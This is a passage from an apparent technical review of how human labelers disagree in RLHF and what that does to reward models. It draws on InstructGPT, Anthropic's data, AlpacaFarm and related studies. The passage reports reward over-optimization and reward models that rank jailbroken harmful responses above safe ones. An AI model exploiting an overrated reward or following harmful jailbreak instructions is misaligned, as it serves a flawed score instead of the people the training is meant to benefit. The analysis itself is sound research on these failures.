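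### New labelers judge the finished models

OpenAI hired the held-out labelers without the screening test, and they produced no training data. For each model, the researchers measured how often people preferred its output to that of a common baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only on human-written demonstrations. The held-out labelers ranked the models much as the training labelers did, and both groups placed every InstructGPT model far above the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT had not simply overfitted to the preferences of the people who trained it.

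This is a reasonable conclusion, but the test was easy to pass because the models differed so much. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers picked this prompt as an illustration, so it isn't typical, but people with very different tastes in fiction would all prefer InstructGPT's response.

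Two groups can also rank the models identically and still disagree about many single comparisons. The original labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. If a second group preferred it equally often, the two groups would agree on 70% of comparisons if their exceptions fell on entirely different prompts, and on 74.5% (0.85² + 0.15²) if the exceptions fell at random. An agreement rate in the seventies can therefore arise because one model is better on average, even if people share no views about where it does worse.

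The new labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% for the screened group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the groups may have judged different material. Most of the training comparisons were between outputs of models that had learned only from demonstrations, and these outputs may have been closer in quality than those in the final evaluation.

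The screening could also have lowered agreement. It selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and people who weigh more considerations may agree less often. Or the unscreened labelers may have shared a shortcut, such as favoring the longer answer, which would raise their agreement without improving their labels.

### Predicting the choices of labelers left out of training

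For the second test, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this for each group, using three random seeds. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices (±0.4 points) by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) by labelers in the group left out. Their advantage over random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, was therefore about one-eighth smaller for new labelers.

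The 72.4% presumably comes from comparisons that were not in the training data. If some of them were, the true drop is even smaller.

A small drop is good evidence that the reward models had not mainly learned the quirks of particular people. For example, if one contractor had supplied much of the data and liked bullet points, a reward model that had learned this taste would have been noticeably worse at predicting other labelers' choices.

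The test is much weaker evidence that labelers shared a standard, because the reward model is not given the labeler's identity. Suppose that 20% of the labelers for the imaginary college-admissions chatbot want to read about the Pell Grant and the rest do not. If the researchers divide the labelers into five groups at random, each group will contain roughly the same minority. A reward model trained on any four groups will predict the majority's preference, so it will be wrong for about 20% of labelers in both the training groups and the held-out group. Accuracy would hardly drop on the held-out group, even though the labelers differ in a stable way.

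The drop would be large only if the groups differed. Most of InstructGPT's labelers lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, so a harder test would have been to train on data from labelers in one region and test on data from labelers in the other.

Neither test can detect an error or a value that all the labelers share. The researchers told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there is no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size and density of the ball. New labelers with the same instructions might well reward such an answer too, and a reward model that had learned to favor hedging would predict their choices correctly.

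### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment with new labelers preliminary. They want more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do. They kept the team at about 40 people because close communication is easier with a small group working full time. They state that this group clearly does not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. More than 96% of the data was in English.

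The preferences of the researchers and of OpenAI's customers mattered too. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases. The customers wrote most of the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

Most comparisons had only one label because of cost. Ouyang and colleagues note that several labels per comparison could have shown where contractors disagree, and so where a single model is unlikely to suit them all. They also doubt that the average preference is always the right target. They suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

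That weight can change which response wins. Suppose that 4 of 40 labelers belong to the group that a joke is about, and all 4 prefer a response without it. Of the other 36, 24 prefer the response with the joke. With equal weights, the response with the joke wins by 24 votes to 16. If each vote from the affected group counts five times, it loses by 32 to 24.

The researchers think no system can match everyone's preferences at once. They raise the option of training models that can follow the preferences of different groups. But they add that such a model might still affect people outside the group that chose it, and that somebody would have to decide which groups to represent.

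*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, treats this as a choice of what to estimate: an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's, or some robust compromise. It also asks under what conditions sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to estimate any of them. One way to let labelers differ is to give each of them a number β, which measures how closely their choices follow the shared scores:

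probability of choosing the first output = σ( β × score gap )

With a score gap of 1.4, a careful labeler with a β of 2 chooses the higher-scoring output 94% of the time, and a careless one with a β of 0.5 does so 67% of the time. Varying β can represent people who apply the same standard with more or less care, but not someone who is just as careful and wants something different on certain prompts. With one choice per comparison, it can be hard to tell a careless labeler from one with different preferences.

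### Asking the same person twice

A direct way to tell whether a labeler's choice reflects a personal standard or a mistake is to show them the same comparison again, after they have had time to forget their first answer.

The calculation is similar to the one for comparing labelers with researchers. For one comparison, let d be the amount by which a particular labeler's chance of choosing the first output exceeds one half. After the correction for chance, the labeler's expected agreement with their own earlier choice is 4d². Averaging over labelers gives

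corrected self-agreement − corrected agreement between labelers = 4 × variance of d

The variance in labelers' chances of choosing the first output is zero if they all have the same chance, and it is largest when half of them always choose one output and half always choose the other. If two labelers agree 72% of the time, as on the 2020 summarization project's training data, how often each labeler makes the same choice when shown the same pair again would indicate how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

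| Agreement with one's own earlier choice | Cause of the disagreement between labelers |
|---|---|
| 72% | Slips and close calls only |
| 86% | Half slips and close calls, half stable differences |
| 100% | Stable differences only |

Self-agreement measures how consistent a labeler is, not whether their choices are correct. For example, a labeler who always picks the longer summary will be very consistent. Labelers may also remember their first answer, which would make their preferences look firmer than they are.

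The public summarization data is not enough to tell which row is closest. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) list the consistency of its labelers as unknown, explaining that this is difficult to measure without repeated judgments. For Anthropic's data, the closest evidence comes from Dsouza and Kovatchev, who checked students against their own separate ratings but did not repeat the judgments exactly.

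Repeating some comparisons would have cost little. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labeling project adds $250. For the 64,832 public summary comparisons, repeating 5% would have added about 3,200 comparisons.

### Repeated ratings in two later datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many responses from labelers do not reflect a settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Their own evidence comes from two later datasets that use 100-point scales, PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were.

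In PRISM, people sometimes rated the same response by the same model to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 such repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 involved content on which nobody could plausibly have a preference, such as greetings. In another 14 repeats, they judged that the person had probably applied different criteria each time.

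These cases show that people sometimes contradict themselves badly. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how often this happens from these cases, because they selected them for their large gaps.

Their broader figure for PRISM is harder to interpret. The typical person gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of pairs with similar prompts. But many of these pairs seem to involve different responses, and someone who rates a good answer above a poor one isn't being inconsistent. In a robustness check, the overall rate was about 55% for identical prompts and 54% for loosely similar ones. If people were mainly reacting to differences between the prompts, identical prompts should have produced a lower rate.

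PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but it includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers consider equivalent apart from the wording. On these, people's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Two of the pairs show why the average matters as well as the number of people who change their answer:

- Two prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app by taking it apart. About 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48 and 49. The individual changes nearly cancelled out, so averaging over people would remove them.
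- Two prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. About 24% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. The wording moved people in the same direction, and averaging would preserve that shift. (It may not be an error, since a reader could reasonably find one request more alarming.)

The paper's most striking result is that removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This sounds like a measure of how much damage unstable answers do, but it depends on a different definition of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they calculated

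inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected for the same number of that person's ratings picked at random

A low ratio means that a person's ratings vary less within a theme than they do overall. But the prompts in a theme differ from each other. Suppose one person rates five prompts about self-harm at 90 each. Another rates three of them at 90 and the other two, which ask about risks in order to avoid them, at 10. The second person's ratings have a much higher variance in this theme, but that person may have the more carefully considered standard and could give the same ratings a month later.

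This may help explain why people with high ratios also judged prompts to be about 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Making exceptions within a theme could also both raise a person's variance and lower their average. In their statistical model, the ratio varied about 4.5 times as much between themes as between people, which is odd for a measure of a person's reliability.

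The reversals come from simulated majorities of only five people. In the appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Any change of voters would reverse some verdicts, and removing a random half would show how many. The 18.6% is therefore good evidence that the choice of raters affects the result, but weak evidence that the excluded raters had no real preferences.

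Evidence from ratings is also hard to apply to the early comparisons, because people use rating scales differently. *PEBS* (2026) presents a method for calibrating reward models to individual raters based on this observation, and argues that pooled scores describe an average rater who matches no actual person. As with the psychiatrists' ratings, differences in how people use a scale need not affect which of two outputs they prefer.

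### Whether it helps to know who is judging

Researchers can also look for stable differences between labelers without repeats. If labelers have lasting standards that show up in the kinds of text they prefer, a reward model should predict their choices better when it is given the labeler's identity. The public summarization data makes this test possible because it identifies the worker behind each label.

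*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes one way to build such a model. The model learns a set of text features from everyone's data, then gives each person their own weights on those features. One person might give more weight to completeness and another to brevity. When there are many people, this takes much less data than training separate models, because there are fewer numbers to learn. With 100 people, 4,000 measurements of each text and 10 shared features, the simplest version has about 41,000 numbers to learn, whereas separate models would have 400,000.

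Dong and colleagues compared eight methods for predicting the choices of the five most active workers in the summarization data. Some trained a separate reward model for each worker, and others trained one model that also received the worker's identity. One method, which looked up a worker's past choices, did little better than guessing. The rest performed about as well as an ordinary reward model that doesn't use the worker's identity.

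The same methods made a large difference on a synthetic dataset whose simulated users were designed to have opposite preferences. At least some of the methods can therefore find strong differences in preference where they exist, which makes the result for summaries more informative.

The study also reports that at least one of the five workers dissented on 49% of comparisons, and at least 30% of the workers dissented on 27%. If all five judged each of these comparisons, the votes were unanimous 51% of the time, four to one 22% of the time, and three to two 27% of the time. A random pair of workers would then have agreed on about 75% of comparisons, close to the 72% that Stiennon and colleagues reported for labelers in general. The next table compares these splits with two simple models of random choice.

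| Vote among five workers | Reported | 17% error rate on every comparison | 40% coin tosses, 4% error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| Four to one | 22% | 41% | 23% |
| Three to two | 27% | 20% | 26% |

The last column fits far better. It suggests that some comparisons had a clear favorite and others had none, and that few labels were wrong when there was a clear favorite. However, this model predicts that a majority of three labels would agree with researchers only about 2 points more often than a single label would. Stiennon and colleagues found a gain of 5 points. The comparisons that all five workers shared may not have been typical, so the 40% is a rough figure at best.

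Vote counts alone can't show whether workers split evenly because they were guessing or because they held opposed standards. The personalization result better fits guesses and close calls, since opposed standards should have made workers' choices easier to predict once the model was given their identities. Workers may still have held standards that were too subtle or too rarely relevant for a reward model to learn from the available data.

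*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, reaches a more positive conclusion about personalization. It reports that reward models tailored to groups of workers matched each group's preferences better. The study measured only how well the models predicted known preferences, so it doesn't show whether the gain justifies the extra computation or improves the generated text.

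The five workers are also a poor sample of the public. OpenAI selected and coached its labelers to agree with its researchers, and these five stayed long enough to label more than anyone else. Each of them chose the same summary as the majority 81% to 87% of the time. In another of Dong and colleagues' datasets, one simulated user sided with the majority only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model didn't capture that user's preferences, but a separate model trained on the user's own choices did. If many people outside the project differed that much from its labelers, tests on the labelers alone would not have revealed it.

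## What disagreement does to the reward model and the trained model

A reward model usually learns from one label per comparison. Disagreement among labelers therefore limits how well the model can predict their choices, and that limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons.

### How accurate a reward model could have been

InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups, and Ouyang and colleagues report that any two of those labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward models may have been as accurate as they could be, but the best possible reward model could also have reached about 84%.

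A reward model has no information about who is judging, so the best it can do is to predict the majority's choice on every comparison. If a share m of labelers favors that choice, with m between 0.5 and 1, the prediction is right with probability m. Two labelers agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Since 1 − m is never larger than m,

m² + (1 − m)² ≤ m² + m(1 − m) = m

The best predictor is therefore right at least as often as two labelers agree, so the limit on its accuracy is at least 72.6%. The two rates are equal only when labelers are unanimous (m = 1) or evenly split (m = 0.5). The limit is exactly 72.6% if labelers are unanimous on 45.2% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54.8%.

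The limit is highest when m is the same on every comparison. The agreement formula, m² + (1 − m)², curves upward, so variation in m raises the agreement rate for a given average m. For a fixed agreement rate, the average m is therefore highest when m doesn't vary. Setting the formula equal to 0.726 gives an m of about 0.836. This case is the independent-error model again, with an error rate of about 16%.

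InstructGPT's reward models were thus between zero and about 11 points below their limit, and the agreement rate alone can't narrow this range. These bounds come from simple arithmetic and do not appear in the InstructGPT paper. They are approximate because the 72.4% and the 72.6% come from different samples of comparisons. The margin of error on the agreement rate alone puts the upper bound anywhere from 82.5% to 84.7%.

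A larger model or more data might help a good deal if the reward model is eleven points below the limit, but neither would improve its predictions of single labels if it is already there. Collecting several labels on each test comparison would have shown which was the case, because a reward model at its limit mispredicts a label on a comparison with a clear favorite only when the labeler goes against the majority.

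If labelers were either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison, a reward model could not be more accurate than the rate at which two labelers agree. Anthropic's data contains weak evidence that some comparisons fall between these extremes. A reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the helpfulness comparisons predicted 72.6% of the labelers' choices in the test set, although Anthropic's labelers and researchers had agreed only about 63% of the time. The evidence is weak because this limit applies to agreement between two labelers, which Anthropic did not publish, and the 63% comes from a sample that may have been unusually hard.

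### What one score learns from people who differ

Predicting the majority's choice is the right goal for a reward model if the majority's choice is the better one. It may not be when people differ in how much an answer matters to them. Suppose that 60% of people get 1 unit more benefit from answer A than from answer B, and the other 40% get 10 units more from B. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, and the fitted score gap is about 0.41 in favor of A. The average benefit favors B:

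average benefit of A over B = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 units

Voters' mistakes can improve the result. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10 units. If nobody made mistakes, A would win with 60% of the votes. But if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those who prefer A vote for it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B almost always vote for B. A then gets 0.6 × 0.73, or about 44% of the votes, and B wins. People make more mistakes when they care less, so the frequency of mistakes carries some information about how much they care.

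A person with a 3-unit preference already follows it 95% of the time, so a 10-unit preference can count for only slightly more. If the majority preferred A by 3 units instead of 1, A would win with 57% of the votes, even though B would still be better by 2.2 units on average.

With more than two outputs, an output's score also depends on which others labelers compared it with. This is because the scores rank outputs by Borda count, each output's average share of the vote against the alternatives, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. The result requires unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

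For example, suppose that 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the vote against each of the others, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would score highest, so including an output that nobody prefers to B changes whether the reward model favors A or B.

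Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that some disagreement is harmless. If hidden context adds an independent random amount to the benefit of each output, always drawn from the same well-behaved distribution, the scores rank outputs by average benefit. Random error in judging quality fits this description, but stable disagreements about particular kinds of output do not. When labelers disagree in that way, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from their comparisons, even with unlimited data. The researchers do not claim that the average is always the right target, and they warn that giving great weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

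Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss in average benefit can be. They let people's benefits range from 0 to 1 and assume that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own benefits multiplied by a factor β. With a β of 5, a person who gets the full benefit from one output and none from the other chooses the first more than 99% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a result better than the best possible average benefit divided by

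(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When β is 5, this factor is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only about 40% of the possible average benefit. Standard training on human feedback has a worse guarantee. Still, if nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, the loss is at most the square of this factor, which leaves at least 16% of the possible benefit when β is 5.

When a penalty or constraint keeps the model close to its starting point, the worst case grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show this with three outputs: one very popular, one mildly useful to most people, and one useful only to a tiny minority. Nearly all comparisons involve the popular output, so the scores of the other two depend mainly on how often each loses to it, and the minority's votes can push their favorite above the mildly useful one. If the starting model almost never writes the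 popular output, the trained model is effectively limited to the other two, and it produces the minority's favorite instead of the one useful to most people.

These are worst cases, not estimates of what happened in any project. The exponential result also requires the outputs people compared to differ greatly from those the starting model tends to write. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between outputs from models trained on demonstrations, and the penalty kept InstructGPT close to a model of the same kind. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the compared outputs match the starting model's.

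### Two kinds of labels in one reward model

Anthropic's labelers worked under two different instructions, so their data allows a practical test. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the comparisons about helpfulness, one on those about harm, and one on both. They then tested all three models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above a safe one on 52% of these prompts, the combined model on 25%, and the harm model on 4%.

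On the ordinary helpfulness test, the combined model was right 68% of the time, a modest decline from 73% for the model trained on helpfulness alone. But it also favored the harmful response on a quarter of the jailbreaks, where the two instructions conflict, a problem that no one could have detected from the helpfulness accuracy alone.

The researchers also tried reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the text of the response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harm data, and 53% for the two combined. As expected, the unexplained share was largest for the combined data. A second version gave lower figures (63%, 53% and 41%), so these percentages are more useful for comparing datasets than for estimating how much of the disagreement is real.

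In the second version, ranking responses by the low end of their range reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the harmful response won from 32% to 13%, without lowering accuracy on helpfulness. Keeping some record of disagreement can therefore help. But the conflict in this test was unusually sharp, because half the labels came from people asked about helpfulness and half from people asked about harm. Differences between labelers given the same instructions would probably be harder to detect.

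### How a small majority becomes a settled habit

The reward model at least keeps a trace of a close vote, in the form of a small score gap. Training the language model can remove even that. If training runs until it fully balances the score against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, then for two responses A and B to the same prompt,

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp( score gap / penalty weight )

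This standard result is the basis of one of the training methods that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulate in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the penalty weight is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, then after a vote of 60 to 40 for A it would give A 60% of the time. In practice the weight is usually much smaller. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used 0.02 when they trained on human labels in *AlpacaFarm*, a study of how well simulated labelers can replace human ones. At that weight, the model would give A 88% of the time after a vote of only 51 to 49, and after a vote of 60 to 40 it would practically never give B.

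Real training stops well before this point, and the right weight depends on the scale of the scores, but the direction of the effect is still clear. Always giving A does no harm if the vote was close because the responses were equally good, but if 40% of people firmly preferred B, they will rarely get it.

### Whether noise makes a model exploit its reward model

Training searches for outputs that get high scores from the reward model. Some of these outputs are good and others are overrated, and a harder search finds more of the overrated ones. Over-optimization occurs when the score keeps rising while output quality falls.

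Random label errors could plausibly make this stage begin earlier. If someone flips a quarter of the labels at random, a vote of 90 to 10 becomes about 70 to 30, which halves the margin in favor of the better output. Estimating that margin with the same relative precision then takes about nine times as many labels. If the dataset stays the same size, the reward model's scores become less reliable, and there are more overrated outputs for training to find.

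Dubois and colleagues tested whether simulated labelers have to be as inconsistent as people to reproduce over-optimization. They first used a single GPT-4 prompt, which matched the majority of three human labelers 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. But its labels were far more consistent than people's. To imitate human variability, they combined 13 simulated labelers based on three OpenAI models and different prompts, then flipped a quarter of the labels used for training.

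The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label, using several methods, including reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The human labels came from 16 crowdworkers, selected because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. For the last column, people compared the models trained by reinforcement learning with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

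| Source of training labels | How often one label differs from the majority of three others | Does more optimization eventually lower quality? | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated labelers, a quarter of labels flipped | 43% | Yes | 43% |
| 13 simulated labelers, no flips | 26% | No (best-of-n only) | Not reported |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No | 50% |

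Random label flips accounted for most of the over-optimization. Using 13 labelers without flips did not produce it, but randomly flipping labels from the single GPT-4 prompt seemed to. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistency between people and within the same person also partly explains over-optimization with human labels.

The experiment supports this explanation less strongly than the table might suggest. The researchers chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced over-optimization, so they had tuned the simulator to show the effect. The crowdworkers' 35% inconsistency also lies between a simulated level that did not cause over-optimization and one that did. The single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the labels and judged the results, so outputs that exploited its quirks, such as a bias toward some format, would have looked like real improvements.

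The win rates judged by people avoid that last problem. Before this training, the model won 44% of comparisons. The heavily flipped labels led to no improvement, while the consistent GPT-4 labels raised the rate to 50%, which shows that noise can prevent the model from improving. But the crowdworkers' labels raised it to 55%, even though they were over three times as inconsistent as GPT-4's. Getting labels from people therefore mattered more than getting consistent labels for training a model whose responses people preferred.

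Newer experiments with controlled noise mostly show a loss of quality rather than a change of direction. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of the training labels were arbitrary, and to 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise lowered the language model's quality under every training method tested, as measured by a separate reward model standing in for people. The study's own method, designed to limit over-optimization, still did so despite the noise.

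Aouad and colleagues ran a larger test, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labelers to supply up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, then used the smaller models to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses per prompt. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from what the large model's scores implied. That is more than the 17% that would explain the disagreement over summaries under the independent-error model.

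The largest improvement that the researchers could reach grew in much the same way with and without noise. It followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% when the number goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99% of the variation in results with clean labels and 95% with noisy ones. A simplified mathematical model in the paper gives a similar limit:

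improvement ≤ s × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here, s is the spread in quality among possible outputs, K is how far training moves the model from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all outputs relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any more improvement, and further training risks over-optimization. Random label errors don't change this limit, although approaching it with noisy labels may take a larger dataset.

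This experiment is good evidence that random error alone does not make training fail, as long as someone stops it at the right point. Aouad and colleagues found that point by checking the large model's true scores, while a project that relies on people has to keep asking them for judgments. All the labels also came from one scorer, so the experiment included no real differences between labelers.

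Over-optimization can happen without noisy labels. According to Aouad and colleagues, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) used labels without random errors and still found that quality rose and then fell as optimization increased. A reward model can also be wrong because it has too little data or because its labelers share an error, and a search for high scores will find those mistakes too.

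Pan and colleagues argue that reward models memorize wrong labels and that later training amplifies the errors. Memorization was a risk in InstructGPT. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on new data. At least some of the damage therefore depends on how researchers use the labels, not only on how many are wrong.

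### The argument from successful training

The strongest reason to think that disagreement did little harm is that the training worked. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of a same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

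Some of this success came from the demonstrations labelers wrote rather than from their comparisons. InstructGPT still won 73.4% of the time (±2 points) against a model trained only on demonstrations. That gain would be hard to explain if the comparisons had been mostly noise.

A noisy signal can produce a gain like this because errors in different directions cancel out. Suppose that ignoring the user's request makes a response lose 60% of its comparisons, so 40% of the labels point the wrong way. Over 1,000 independent comparisons, chance would typically move the rate by only about 1.5 points, so it is very unlikely to explain a 10-point departure from an even split. A reward model can therefore learn reliably that responses should follow the request, even if it can't predict individual labels very well.

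InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 is much weaker evidence about contested prompts. GPT-3 often failed to do what users asked. If a customer wanted an advertisement claiming that a vitamin cures colds, it might have responded with a list of further requests for advertisements. Most people would like either a persuasive advertisement that makes the false claim or an honest one that leaves it out better than that list. InstructGPT would beat GPT-3 whichever of the two it had learned to write, so its win rate can't show whether training had settled on the right one.

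People may disagree on many prompts even when the win rate is 85%. For example, that would happen if everyone preferred InstructGPT on 70% of prompts and people split evenly on the other 30%.

For *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts on topics where cultural, religious or regional background might affect people's views. Three of them saw each prompt and marked each of its three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so a training target with a single winner would discard a response that most of the judges accepted.

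That percentage shows that people often accept several answers, but not that the answers reflect different outlooks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgment had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more accepted responses. The paper's example is better evidence of different outlooks. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A model trained to give the more popular answer would do well on average but leave out a date that matters to many people in Sabah and Sarawak.

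InstructGPT shows how a model can improve on average while people still dispute its behavior where standards conflict. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more than a GPT-3 of the same size when told to be as biased as possible. Ouyang and colleagues consider its tendency to follow even harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. But labelers had prioritized helpfulness to the user when they produced the training data, so the model was doing what its training rewarded. More labels under the same instructions would have taught it to do this more reliably.
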